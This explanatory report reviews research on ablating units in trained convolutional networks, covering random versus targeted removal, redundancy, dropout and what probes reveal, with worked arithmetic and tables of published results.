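# Redundancy and critical neurons in trained convolutional networks

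## What it means to remove part of a trained network

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns to classify images from labelled examples. Its main working parts are filters, small grids of numbers that respond to patterns such as edges and textures, and a large network has thousands of them. To find out what the filters contribute, researchers can switch some of them off and count how many test images the network still classifies correctly. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, did this to Inception-v3, a Google network with 17,216 filters. Removing 20 filters at random left its accuracy unchanged, but removing 20 chosen with a scoring method cut it from 74% to 8%.

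Removing 20 filters from a network can therefore leave its performance intact or almost stop it from working, depending on which 20 are removed. Most of the central experiments on this effect date from 2017 to 2020, when convolutional networks were still the standard tool for computer vision. In the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) say that convolutional networks dominated the field from roughly 2012 to 2020, and that transformers, a different kind of network, have taken over since 2021.

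### The parts of a convolutional network

A computer stores a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as a grid with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 3,072 in total. Li and colleagues use such an image as their worked example, with a filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels and all three colours. The filter consists of 75 numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. To apply the filter at one place in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the image number underneath it, adds up the 75 products, and adds one more trained number, the bias. The resulting number is high where that patch of the image matches the filter's pattern.

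The network repeats this calculation at every position where the filter fits. A 5-by-5 filter fits in 28 positions along each side of a 32-by-32 image, so the results form a 28-by-28 grid of numbers. This grid, called the feature map (the lecture's term is "activation map"), shows where in the image the pattern occurs and how strongly.

A layer is a set of filters applied to the same input. Six filters produce six feature maps, which the next layer takes together as its input. Each 5 × 5 filter in that next layer therefore covers all six maps and has 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 weights. Between layers, a function called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zeros. Filters in the first layer often learn edges at particular angles or contrasts between colours. Deeper filters tend to learn larger structures, such as eyes or letters, because they combine the maps from earlier layers.

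Many networks end in fully connected layers, where each neuron computes a weighted sum of all its inputs instead of sliding over an image. The final layer produces a score for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Accuracy is the share of test images for which that answer is correct. Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. A network with 8% accuracy is therefore badly damaged but still performs well above chance.

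In this report, a unit is either one filter and the feature map it produces, or one neuron in a fully connected layer. A weight is one trained number on one connection. A unit usually has dozens or thousands of weights.

### Removing a unit, removing a weight and corrupting a weight

The word ablation comes from medicine and neuroscience. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the biological version, in which researchers damage a small part of an animal's nervous system in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer, as in studies of hearing and vision in cats. The method suits artificial networks better than brains. Morcos and Barrett (2018) point out in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that an experimenter can delete exactly one artificial neuron, a precision that neuroscientists cannot reach.

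Ablating a unit means replacing its output with a value that does not depend on the image. The most common choices are zero and the unit's average output. Meyes and colleagues set a filter's weights and bias to zero, which forces its feature map to zero. Ghorbani and Zou held each removed filter at its mean output over a set of validation images, so that later layers would still receive a signal of the usual average size, but with no information in it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the term "total ablation" for methods whose replacement value is independent of the input. They also found that the choice of value can greatly change the measured damage. The basic experiment leaves every other weight unchanged, with no retraining afterwards.

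Removing a unit is a much bigger operation than removing a weight. Suppose the six-filter layer above is followed by a layer with ten filters. Ablating one of the six disables its 75 weights and its bias. It also leaves 25 weights in each of the ten later filters, 250 in total, with no informative input. *SPRUNN* (2026), a paper on shrinking networks, likewise notes that deleting a filter also deletes an input channel of the following layer. Removing a single weight sets one of the filter's 75 weights to zero, and the filter still produces a feature map, though a slightly different one.

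The difference is not always obvious in published papers, because "neuron" can mean a single weight or a whole filter. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use it for a single weight in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, and they warn that zeroing one weight is a different operation from deactivating a whole filter. "Removing 10% of neurons" can therefore mean zeroing 10% of the weights or deactivating 10% of the filters.

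Corrupting a weight leaves it in place but gives it the wrong value. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, reverse a weight's sign, which changes just one bit in memory. They illustrate the effect with a filter that detects horizontal edges. A standard filter of this kind has the weights 1, 2, 1 in its top row, zeros in the middle row and −1, −2, −1 in the bottom row. On a patch of uniform brightness b, which has no edge, the products cancel and the output is correctly zero. Removing the −2 by setting it to 0 raises the output to 2b, and changing it to +2 raises the output to 4b. In general, removing a weight w on an input x shifts the sum by the size of wx, and reversing its sign shifts it by twice as much.

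An ablated unit passes on no information about the image, whereas a unit with a reversed weight passes on a false signal, which every later layer processes like any other. If a network's performance collapses after a sign reversal, the cause may be the false signal rather than the loss of something the network needed.

### Random ablation, targeted ablation and pruning

In random ablation, the experimenter selects units at random, usually repeating the draw many times and averaging the results to estimate the typical effect of losing that many units. In targeted ablation, the experimenter uses a score or a search to select units whose removal should damage performance. Plotting accuracy against the number of units removed gives an ablation curve. The same network can have a flat curve for random removal and a steep drop for targeted removal.

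A critical subset is a small group of units whose removal lowers accuracy far more than the removal of a random group of the same size. Experiments that remove units at random can easily miss such a subset. If an experimenter draws 20 of the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 at random, the chance of hitting even one of a particular 20 is about 2%, so an average over a handful of draws will probably show no sign of them.

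The random group has to be a fair comparison. If the chosen units are all in one sensitive layer, the damage may come from disrupting that layer rather than from losing those particular units. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), a study of language models, addresses this by drawing the same number of random neurons from each type of component separately. Removing these neurons caused only limited harm. The study also measured how many random neurons must be removed to match the damage from removing a few chosen ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, accuracy on four benchmarks fell to zero only when random removal approached 10% of all neurons. The gap between random and targeted removal evidently also occurs outside convolutional networks.

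Pruning also removes parts of a trained network, but in order to shrink it. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure as training a large network fully, removing the connections or structures that seem unnecessary, and optionally training the remainder a little more to recover lost accuracy. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, while structured pruning removes whole groups of them, such as entire filters. Engineers who prune look for the parts that matter least, not the critical ones that targeted ablation is meant to find.

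In recovery training, a damaged network trains further while the removed parts stay at zero. The surviving weights may take over the functions of those parts during this training, so good accuracy afterward shows that the smaller network can learn the task, but not that the original network could do without the missing units.

### Measuring the damage

Let N be the set of all units in a network and V its accuracy, and let S be the set of units that an experimenter removes. The damage from removing S is

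D(S) = V(N) − V(N without S).

For the 20 chosen filters of Inception-v3, D = 74 − 8 = 66 percentage points. For 20 random filters, D was zero. V is Ghorbani and Zou's notation for any performance score. If V is the accuracy on one class, D is the drop in that class's accuracy, which can be large even when the average over all classes barely changes. Removal sometimes improves the score, which makes D negative.

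D is a property of the set as a whole, and in general it does not equal the sum of the damage from removing each member alone. Three cases with two units show why. In each case, the units together supply a function, and losing that function entirely causes damage of 1.

| Arrangement | D, first unit alone | D, second unit alone | D, both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
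| Separate functions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Jointly needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The interaction is the damage from removing both units together, minus the sum of the damages from removing each alone.

Duplicates are the simplest case of redundancy. Two filters might detect the same vertical edge, with either one sufficient for the layers that follow. Removing either filter alone does not affect performance, so an experimenter who tests units one at a time will conclude that both are unnecessary. The experimenter has to remove both to discover that the network needs at least one. Random ablation is poor at finding such pairs, because a random draw of 20 filters from Inception-v3 would contain both members of a given pair only about once in 780,000 draws.

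In specialisation, the units have separate functions; one might help to recognise zebras and the other police vans. This is the only one of the three arrangements in which the damages from single removals add up to the correct total. In joint dependence, the function needs both units, as when a later unit responds to a face only if an eye detector and a mouth detector are both active. Removing either detector destroys the whole function, so the two damages sum to 2 instead of 1 and overstate the units' importance.

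Researchers who study the inner workings of language models draw the same distinctions using logic gates. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare a component that works if A or B is intact with one that needs both. Disabling A alone has no effect in the OR case but breaks the output in the AND case. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third gate, the ADDER, whose inputs each contribute part of the output. Together, the three gates cover all three rows of the table. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup routes to one function, while AND gates often joined routes that supplied different necessary functions.

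Real measurements are rarely as clean as 0, 0 and 1. A backup may work less well than the original, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components compensated for only about 0.7 of a lost effect. Removing the main component in that case would still show a damage of 0.3, which a reader could easily mistake for the full value of a minor unit.

### Two senses of "implicitly selected"

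Critical subsets are usually selected implicitly, meaning that nobody chooses the units for a known function, but the group is still far from random. Both training and the experimenter's rule for choosing units determine which ones it contains. An experimenter could instead select units explicitly, for example by checking what the filters do and then removing every one that responds to dog faces.

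Before training, no filter in a plain convolutional layer is reserved for a particular job. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) explains that the layer's units are interchangeable, because the network computes exactly the same function if two of them are swapped and the connections in the adjacent layer are rearranged to match. The weights start at random values, and training determines what each filter detects. A second network with the same design but a different random start may have a similar filter elsewhere in the layer, or may have none. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early comparison of such networks, therefore looked for a reordering of the units that would match them one to one.

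Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, tracked this sorting as networks learned CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They scored each unit on how strongly it passed on variation in its input and on how closely its output tracked the network's margin in favour of the correct class. At the random start, the two rankings largely agreed, with correlations of 0.71 in the network ResNet-18 and 0.72 in VGG-16. By the end of training, the correlations had fallen to 0.22 and 0.02, although the training procedure did not require the two properties to diverge. A unit can therefore be highly informative about the class and still be dispensable, if other units in its layer carry much the same information.

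Different rules for choosing which parts of a network to remove can select mostly different parts. Chen and colleagues ranked a network's weights by size and, separately, by the accuracy lost when each was removed alone. At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

The two-unit table shows how much the scoring rule can affect which units are identified as critical. Ranking units by the damage from removing each alone gives every duplicate a score of 0 and every jointly needed unit a score of 1, so the duplicates would never be identified. The Shapley value, which Ghorbani and Zou used, averages what a unit adds across the possible combinations of other units present. It is 0.5 for each unit in all three arrangements, so ranking by it would not exclude the duplicates,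 but would not distinguish them from specialists or jointly needed units either.

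## Deleting units at random from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) reported an early measurement of random damage in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They took AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, already trained on ImageNet, and damaged it without any retraining. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five highest-scoring guesses. The intact network scored 79.1% on this measure, and random guessing would score 0.5%.

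The researchers first damaged all the layers at once. Because the layers differed so much, they switched to damaging one layer at a time, with three to five random draws at each level of damage. In one experiment, they set a randomly chosen share of a layer's weights to zero. In another, they removed the same share of whole units by zeroing all their incoming weights.

| Layer with half of its weights removed | Score afterwards | Share of the original score lost |
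|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 26.9% | 66.0% |
| Second convolutional | 60.7% | 23.2% |
| Third, fourth and fifth convolutional | at least 70.8% | under 10.5% |

The first two fully connected layers were even more robust, and removing 80% of their weights lowered the score by less than 5%. This is not very surprising, because AlexNet's designers trained those layers with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

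Removing whole units did more harm than removing the same share of weights in every layer and at every level of damage between 10% and 90%, with one exception (90% of the second layer). The second to fifth convolutional layers tolerated the loss of weights well, but the score fell almost in a straight line as units were removed. A straight line from 79.1% down to chance would pass through about 40% at the halfway point, so losing half the filters in these layers did substantial harm.

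Removing filters from the first convolutional layer reduced the score much more. Removing 30% of its 96 filters reduced the score by over 70% of its original value, and removing half reduced it by over 95%, to below 4%.

### Why the first layer is fragile

Cheney and colleagues offer several explanations, but their experiments do not distinguish between them. One is that a filter in a higher layer combines many feature maps from the layer below, and some of those maps detect overlapping features. If a few maps are removed, the others can often compensate. A first-layer filter receives only pixels and may lack this redundancy.

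The results also suggest that the first-layer filters depend on one another. Accuracy fell most steeply at the start, when the layer was still nearly complete, and removing a filter from an already depleted layer made little difference. This would be expected if a filter is of little use to the next layer without the others.

The position of the layer could matter too, since an error in the first layer passes through all the others. In that case the damage should shrink steadily from each layer to the next, but in AlexNet it levelled off from the third layer upward. The first layer is also the narrowest of the five, with 96 filters against 256 or 384 in the others. It is unlikely that width fully explains the difference, because the second and fifth layers both have 256 filters and the second was clearly more sensitive to losing weights.

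An early layer can be about as resilient to noise as the later ones. Cheney and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of VGG-16, a deeper network, and again found the later layers more resilient overall. The network's second convolutional layer was an exception. Noise as large as the spread of that layer's weights lowered the score by only 3.6%, about as little as in the later layers.

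### Networks that memorise and networks that generalise

AlexNet is a single trained network, so we cannot tell from it whether a network's tolerance of damage is related to how well it has learned its task. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind studied this question in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. Generalisation is how well a network classifies images it did not see in training.

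They studied three kinds of network: a fully connected network with two hidden layers for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), and ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, for ImageNet. In the MNIST network they ablated units from every layer. In the two convolutional networks they ablated feature maps only from the last three layers, which hold 1,536 of the 2,816 maps in the CIFAR-10 network. Their main curves for the convolutional networks therefore don't show the effect of ablating the early layers, where AlexNet was weakest.

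They removed units cumulatively in ten random orders, setting each removed unit's output to zero. On CIFAR-10, they had found that holding a feature map at its average instead did significantly more harm. Ghorbani and Zou later used averages for Inception-v3, so their curves are not directly comparable with these.

To get networks that cannot generalise, Morcos and colleagues shuffled the labels of some or all of the training images. An image of a frog might then be labelled "truck", and the network could only get it right by memorising it. The networks still reached close to 100% accuracy on their training images, so they measured how quickly that accuracy fell as they deleted units. In all three designs, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels, although shuffling a larger share of the labels did not always make the loss come sooner. Adding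 random noise to every unit, instead of deleting units, gave the same result on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

They had expected this because a network that memorises has to store something for each image, and so uses more of its capacity than one that has found a general rule it can use for many images. Deleting a unit at random from the memorising network is therefore more likely to remove one that is in use.

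Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, a less extreme case than shuffled labels. The networks had the same design but differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five networks that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, networks with higher generalisation error had a smaller area under the ablation curve, which is large when accuracy stays high as more units are deleted. The results formed separate clusters, as if networks jumped from one regime to another, but the relation also appeared within clusters.

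Across another 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings, the rank correlation between the area under the ablation curve and test accuracy was 0.914. Morcos and colleagues then tried using the area to choose among 48 randomly drawn settings. They picked the best one only 13% of the time, but one of the best five 83% of the time. On average, their choice was 1 percentage point less accurate than the best available.

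This is good evidence that robustness and accuracy are correlated in networks of this kind, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. Learning rate varied in both experiments, and batch size also varied in the larger correlation. Either setting could affect robustness and accuracy separately.

### Later tests of the link

In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) trained 324 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with varied settings. They measured how many randomly chosen weights they could remove from each network before its training loss rose by more than 10%. Their test removes weights rather than units, but it addresses much the same question.

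Across all 324 networks, those that tolerated more removal had a smaller gap between training and test performance. The Kendall correlation was 0.584, which means that the more tolerant network also had the smaller gap in about 79% of pairs. When only one setting varied at a time, the average correlation dropped to 0.209, or about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

| Setting that varied | Kendall correlation |
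|---|---|
| Dropout rate | 0.63 |
| Depth | 0.26 |
| Width | 0.07 |
| Data augmentation | 0.05 |
| Weight decay | 0.04 |

Most of the link in this collection thus came from comparing networks with different dropout rates. Dropout is known to improve generalisation, and it also trains a network to cope with missing parts, so the two would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. Kuhn and colleagues tested statistically for a direct causal connection and found only weak support. Their results do not contradict the 0.914, which came from varying learning rate and batch size, but they suggest that the strength of the link depends heavily on which networks are compared.

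By contrast, *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports that networks that were disrupted more by the removal of parts during training went on to generalise better, up to a threshold beyond which more disruption did not help. However, training continued after the removals, so the surviving weights could adapt to the damage, and the result does not measure how sensitive a finished network is.

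In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) tested the link outside convolutional networks. They trained a network with 256 hidden units to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. Such networks often memorise the training examples first and only much later begin to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. The researchers switched off random units at several stages of training. After 1,000 passes through the data, accuracy on new sums had begun to rise, but switching off even a small share of units disturbed it. After about 1,500 passes, the network had generalised. Its accuracy was then largely unaffected with up to 20% of units off and did not fall substantially until about 50% were off.

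This fits the earlier finding, with the advantage of following one network instead of comparing many. The measurements from the first 500 passes are not very informative, though, because accuracy on new sums was still close to zero and ablation could hardly lower it.

Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, found a looser relation between stability and accuracy in 19 small language models. They switched off random parts of each model at a rate of 10%, a common dropout rate in training, and repeated the test 100 times. The smallest models gave perfectly stable answers, but mid-sized models were the most accurate, so stability was clearly no substitute for measuring accuracy. One model's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 49.7%. Another's fell from 80% to 70%, yet it was still among the five most accurate under dropout.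 The test set had only 200 items, so small differences mean little.

None of these later studies repeats the 200-network comparison. The safest reading is that memorisation makes networks more fragile, but among networks that have learned real patterns, the link is weaker and depends on how they were trained.

### Dropout and the number of copies

Morcos and colleagues argued that dropout prepares a network for random ablation only up to a point. Dropout removes some units at each training step, and a network with enough spare capacity can protect a function by copying it to several units. Once there are enough copies for the dropout rate used, extra copies bring no benefit during training.

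Some arithmetic makes the argument concrete. Suppose a function has c copies, any one of which is enough, and the experimenter deletes a random share f of the units. Each copy disappears with probability f, so the whole function disappears with probability of about

f<sup>c</sup>.

The formula is approximate because each deletion slightly changes the odds for the units that remain. If a layer of 100 units contains three copies of the same unit, deleting 30 units at random has a 2.5% chance of removing all three, while the formula gives 2.7%.

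At a dropout rate of 0.1, two copies are enough to keep the risk of losing the function at 1%. Keeping the risk at or below 1% takes three copies at a rate of 0.2 and four at a rate of 0.3. Four copies protect much less against heavier damage. If 80% of the units are deleted, there is a 41% chance of losing all four.

To test the argument, Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, some on true labels and some on completely shuffled ones. Both kinds lost little training accuracy until the share of deleted units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster, as the argument predicts for networks that memorise.

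The networks trained on true labels, by contrast, were all about equally robust whatever their dropout rate. If their robustness came mainly from copies made in response to dropout, a higher rate should have made them more robust. Most of it seems to have come from something else about learning a real pattern.

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, studied what dropout changes inside small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with three hidden layers of five units each. In some networks, they silenced one randomly chosen unit of a given layer on every pass during training. Removing one unit from that layer after training lowered test accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. Accuracy with all units present was practically the same in both, so dropout made the networks much more robust to losing a unit without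 improving generalisation.

The protection did not consist mainly of full copies. For each unit, Gutknecht and colleagues measured the information about the digit that only that unit could supply. They summed this over the layer and divided it by the layer's total information. This ratio, a measure of vulnerability, fell by a factor of about 100. They also summed the information each unit gave by itself and divided it by the same total. If the units were all perfect copies, this second ratio would equal the number of copies. It rose only moderately, in the first of the three layers.

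A network can retain information after losing any one unit, even if no single unit holds a full copy. Gutknecht and colleagues give the example of information that any two of three units supply together but no unit supplies alone. Deleting one unit does no harm, but deleting two destroys the function. Training that silences one unit at a time does not penalize the network for failing when it loses two.

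Either kind of protection uses some of a network's capacity. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), raising the dropout rate cut the effective number of features in small networks by up to half, with the largest reductions in the narrowest networks. The paper proposes that spreading each feature over several units leaves space for fewer features. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) reports that networks under heavier dropout discarded irrelevant input and stored the important information redundantly.

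Morcos and colleagues found a clearer result for batch normalisation than for dropout. Batch normalisation adjusts each unit's output during training so that its average and spread across a batch of images stay at set values. It does not delete units, so it does not directly train the network to cope with missing ones. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were still consistently and substantially more robust to random ablation than those trained without it, across four networks of each kind and ten random deletion orders per network. The units in the normalised networks also responded less selectively to single classes, which would be consistent with information being spread more evenly, but the experiment did not show that this caused the robustness, and the reason remains unknown.

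### What a flat curve can hide

The same arithmetic helps interpret the shape of an ablation curve. The table gives the probability that deleting a share of the units at random destroys a function, for different ways of storing that function.

| How the network stores the function | 10% deleted | 30% deleted | 50% deleted | 80% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, no copies | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
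| Three units, any one is enough | 0.1% | 2.7% | 12.5% | 51% |
| Three units, any two are enough | 2.8% | 22% | 50% | 90% |
| Three units, all needed | 27% | 66% | 88% | 99% |

If a layer had many functions of one type, the average share lost would follow the corresponding row. Full copies give a curve that stays flat and then drops, and single units without copies give a straight line, like the one in AlexNet's second to fifth convolutional layers. Functions that need all their units give a steep early fall, as in AlexNet's first layer. However, the curve's shape is inconclusive evidence of how a layer stores its functions, because accuracy is not a count of functions and a layer with a mixture of types could also produce a nearly straight line.

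Random deletion is also an inefficient way to destroy a function with three copies. Deleting a random 30% of the 1,536 feature maps in the last three layers of the CIFAR-10 network (about 460 maps) would remove all three copies in only 2.7% of draws. Someone who knew where the copies were would need to delete only three maps, or 0.2% of the total.

Suppose that losing this function lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points. At 30% deletion, the average curve would fall by 0.027 × 50, or about 1.4 points, and an experimenter would hardly notice. The spread between individual draws is more revealing, because a draw that removed all three copies would stand out. But with ten random orders, there is about a three in four chance that none would have done so at this level of deletion.

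A flat accuracy curve under random deletion therefore suggests that most groups of that size in the tested layers are dispensable, as long as the remaining units stay in place. It does not rule out the existence of a small group that is indispensable.

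## How much of a layer is spare, and what makes it so

The experiments so far removed some units from a layer. A harsher test keeps only a small random group of units and discards the rest. If that group is a fifth of the layer, any particular unit has a four in five chance of being removed, whereas removing a few random units nearly always leaves it in place.

### Keeping a random fifth of the layer

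Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, ran this test on networks already trained on ImageNet. Their main example is ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units in its penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. They picked units from this layer at random and trained a linear probe on the outputs of those units alone, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A linear probe is a classifier that scores each class with a weighted sum of its inputs. Most of the probes classified images from datasets other than ImageNet.

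On CIFAR-10, a probe using a random 20% of the layer (about 410 units) came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe using the whole layer. Results barely differed among five random picks of each size, which is why the researchers call the redundancy "diffused". If only a few particular units were useful, some picks would have included more of them than others and scored higher.

Five random selections are too few to find the rare ones that perform badly. But each selection discarded 80% of the layer, so if the task had needed ten particular units together, the network would have failed almost every time, because a random fifth of the layer contains all ten only about once in ten million draws.

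To compare networks, Nanda and colleagues defined diffused redundancy as

DR = 1 − f/n,

where n is the number of units in the layer and f is the smallest number of random units whose probe reaches, on average, a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy. DR is therefore the part of the layer that is spare for a given task. The table uses a share of 90%, a looser standard than the 5% above.

| Network (units in the layer) | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Pets, 37 classes | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | Flowers, 102 classes |
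|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (512) | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 (2,048) | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 (2,048) | 95% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| VGG-16 (4,096) | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

The same ResNet-50 layer is 90% spare for CIFAR-10 but only 20% spare for Flowers, so it makes little sense to call a layer redundant without naming the task. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes may need more units, which roughly fits the table. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, though, because CIFAR-100 and Flowers have almost the same number and ResNet-50 needs far more units for Flowers.

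A layer's width also affects how much of it is spare. In a ResNet-50 with only eight units in its penultimate layer, the probe needed about 90% of them. Dropout had almost no effect at rates from 0.1 to 0.8.

Adversarial training, which uses images slightly altered to mislead the network, increased the redundancy on all four tasks. The researchers also compared groups of units using CKA, an index from 0 to 1 that is high when two groups arrange the same images in a similar way. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, a random 10% of the layer's units scored above 0.9 against the whole layer, and two separate random 10% groups scored about 0.8 against each other. In the ordinary ResNet-50, two groups had to be twice as large to reach a similar value.

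A layer can behave like this without containing exact copies of its units. Nanda and colleagues also trained probes on the layer's principal components, the directions along which its outputs vary most from image to image. A probe trained on a random group of more than about 20% of the units did about as well as one trained on the same number of top components. This suggests that the outputs vary mainly along a limited number of directions and that each direction involves many units, so almost any large group of units captures all of them.

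### Information that is present and information that is used

A new probe's weights are trained for the units it reads, but the original network's weights are fixed. Suppose units A and B carry the same signal, and the network's final layer gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. A probe trained on B alone will read the signal perfectly, yet removing A from the original network destroys the function that depends on that signal, because the final layer doesn't use B. The 20% result therefore shows that many units carry information about the classes, but not that the original network could do its job with a random fifth of the layer.

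Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared what a probe can read from a group of units with what the network loses when that group is removed. They used AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, all trained on ImageNet. For one class at a time, they sorted the units of each layer by how much more strongly each unit responded to that class than to other images, and by how active it was overall. They divided each scale into four, which gave 16 groups of equal size per layer.

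They then trained a probe to recognise the class from each group alone. Separately, they set the group's outputs to zero in the original network and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

The two tests often disagreed. Probes did best on units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other images, yet removing many of these groups had little or no effect on the network's answers. Removing the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active caused the largest losses. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, this lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places for pictures of bookcases. For juncos, a kind of small bird, the loss never exceeded 60 places. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, some of the other groups also mattered.

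This is good evidence that a probe is a poor guide to which units a network relies on, but weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the groups whose removal did little harm. Hayne and colleagues removed one group at a time, so a group with a backup elsewhere in the layer would also look harmless. The role of activity is uncertain too. Setting a very active unit to zero changes the next layer's input more than silencing a quiet one, so part of the damage may come from the sudden change in signal level. Holding the units at their average outputs instead would have helped to separate out this effect.

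Testing whether the original network can work with a random part of a layer requires keeping the original final weights. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) did this in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, using the convolutional network Wide-ResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They kept a random group of units in the last hidden layer, set the others to zero and retrained nothing. They drew 500 random groups at each size, compared with five in the probe experiments.

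On CIFAR-10, about 100 of the layer's 512 units were enough to keep accuracy on the training images near 100%. On CIFAR-100, it took about 200 of 1,024. Both are roughly a fifth of the layer, so in these networks the original classifier, and not just a new one, can work without most of the layer's units.

The remaining four fifths still helped a little on new images. Doimo and colleagues compared the test error of a group of w units with the error of 20 full networks combined. Above the critical size, the gap between the two shrank in proportion to

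1/√w.

Going from 128 units to 512 therefore halves the gap. The error in an average of repeated measurements shrinks at the same rate, and the researchers think the layer works similarly. In their interpretation, each large group of units holds a nearly complete record of the same features with its own small random errors, and extra units average those errors out. They checked this by reconstructing the whole layer's outputs from a random group. Above the critical size, the reconstruction was almost perfect and its small errors were practically uncorrelated.

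The last hidden layer is probably the easiest place to find such tolerance. The class scores are weighted sums of its outputs, so removing a random 80% of the units tends to shrink all the scores by a similar factor and leave their order mostly unchanged. An earlier layer feeds further filters and ReLUs, so a weaker signal there can change later computations. When Cheney and colleagues removed units from AlexNet's second to fifth convolutional layers, accuracy fell almost linearly. Nanda and colleagues found similar redundancy in the middle layers of ResNet-50, but only with newly trained probes.

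### Removable units and repeated units

Wider networks usually classify at least as well as narrower ones of the same design, which raises the question of what their extra units do. In *Removable and/or Repeated Units Emerge in Overparametrized Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) looked for two kinds of surplus unit, which a later version of the paper calls "frivolous units". The network can lose a removable unit without a significant change in its output, while a repeated unit's activity closely follows that of another unit.

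They trained small AlexNets on CIFAR-10, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, at a quarter to four times the standard width. To measure removability, they switched off a random share of a layer's units and counted the test images whose predicted label stayed the same. In convolutional layers they switched off filters at individual positions in the image, which is milder than removing whole feature maps. They summarised each curve of unchanged labels against the share of units switched off by the area under it.

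Casper and colleagues measured repetition by calculating the correlation between every pair of units in a layer and counting how many others each unit correlated with above 0.5 in absolute value. Pairwise correlation misses a unit whose output is a combination of several others. Casper and colleagues also describe a broader measure, the smallest number of principal components that can rebuild the layer's outputs within a set error. If 60 components could rebuild the outputs of 100 units, about 40 units would be linearly dependent on the rest.

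It is easy to assume that a repeated unit must be removable, but Casper and colleagues constructed a counterexample. Take a narrow network in which a unit with output u has a final weight of 1. A wider network could contain two exact copies of this unit, with final weights of 10.5 and −9.5. Together they contribute

10.5u − 9.5u = u,

so the two networks give identical answers. Removing the second copy leaves 10.5u, and removing the first leaves −9.5u. Either change could easily alter the predicted class.

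Two units can be perfectly correlated, so that a probe could read all the information from either one, and still both be needed. If removing either one alone breaks the function, their interaction in an ablation experiment is −1, whereas true duplicates have an interaction of +1. Similar activity is therefore not enough to show that one unit can stand in for another. Nor does a unit have to resemble another to be removable, since removing a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect.

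In the trained AlexNets, the type of surplus depended on the starting weights. Three common methods draw these weights at random, each with a different variance. In the formulas, fan-in is the number of connections into a unit and fan-out is the number out of it.

| Starting recipe | Variance of starting weights | Removable units as width grows | Repeated units as width grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glorot | 2/(fan-in + fan-out) | More | Only slightly more |
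| LeCun | 1/fan-in | More | More, with some sharp jumps |
| He | 2/fan-in | Roughly constant | Many more |

He and Glorot initialization can give very different variances. In the first layer of the standard-width AlexNet, each filter covers 5 × 5 pixels in three colours, so the fan-in is 75. The layer has 96 filters, so the fan-out by the usual convention is 5 × 5 × 96 = 2,400. The variance under He initialization is then 33 times the variance under Glorot initialization.

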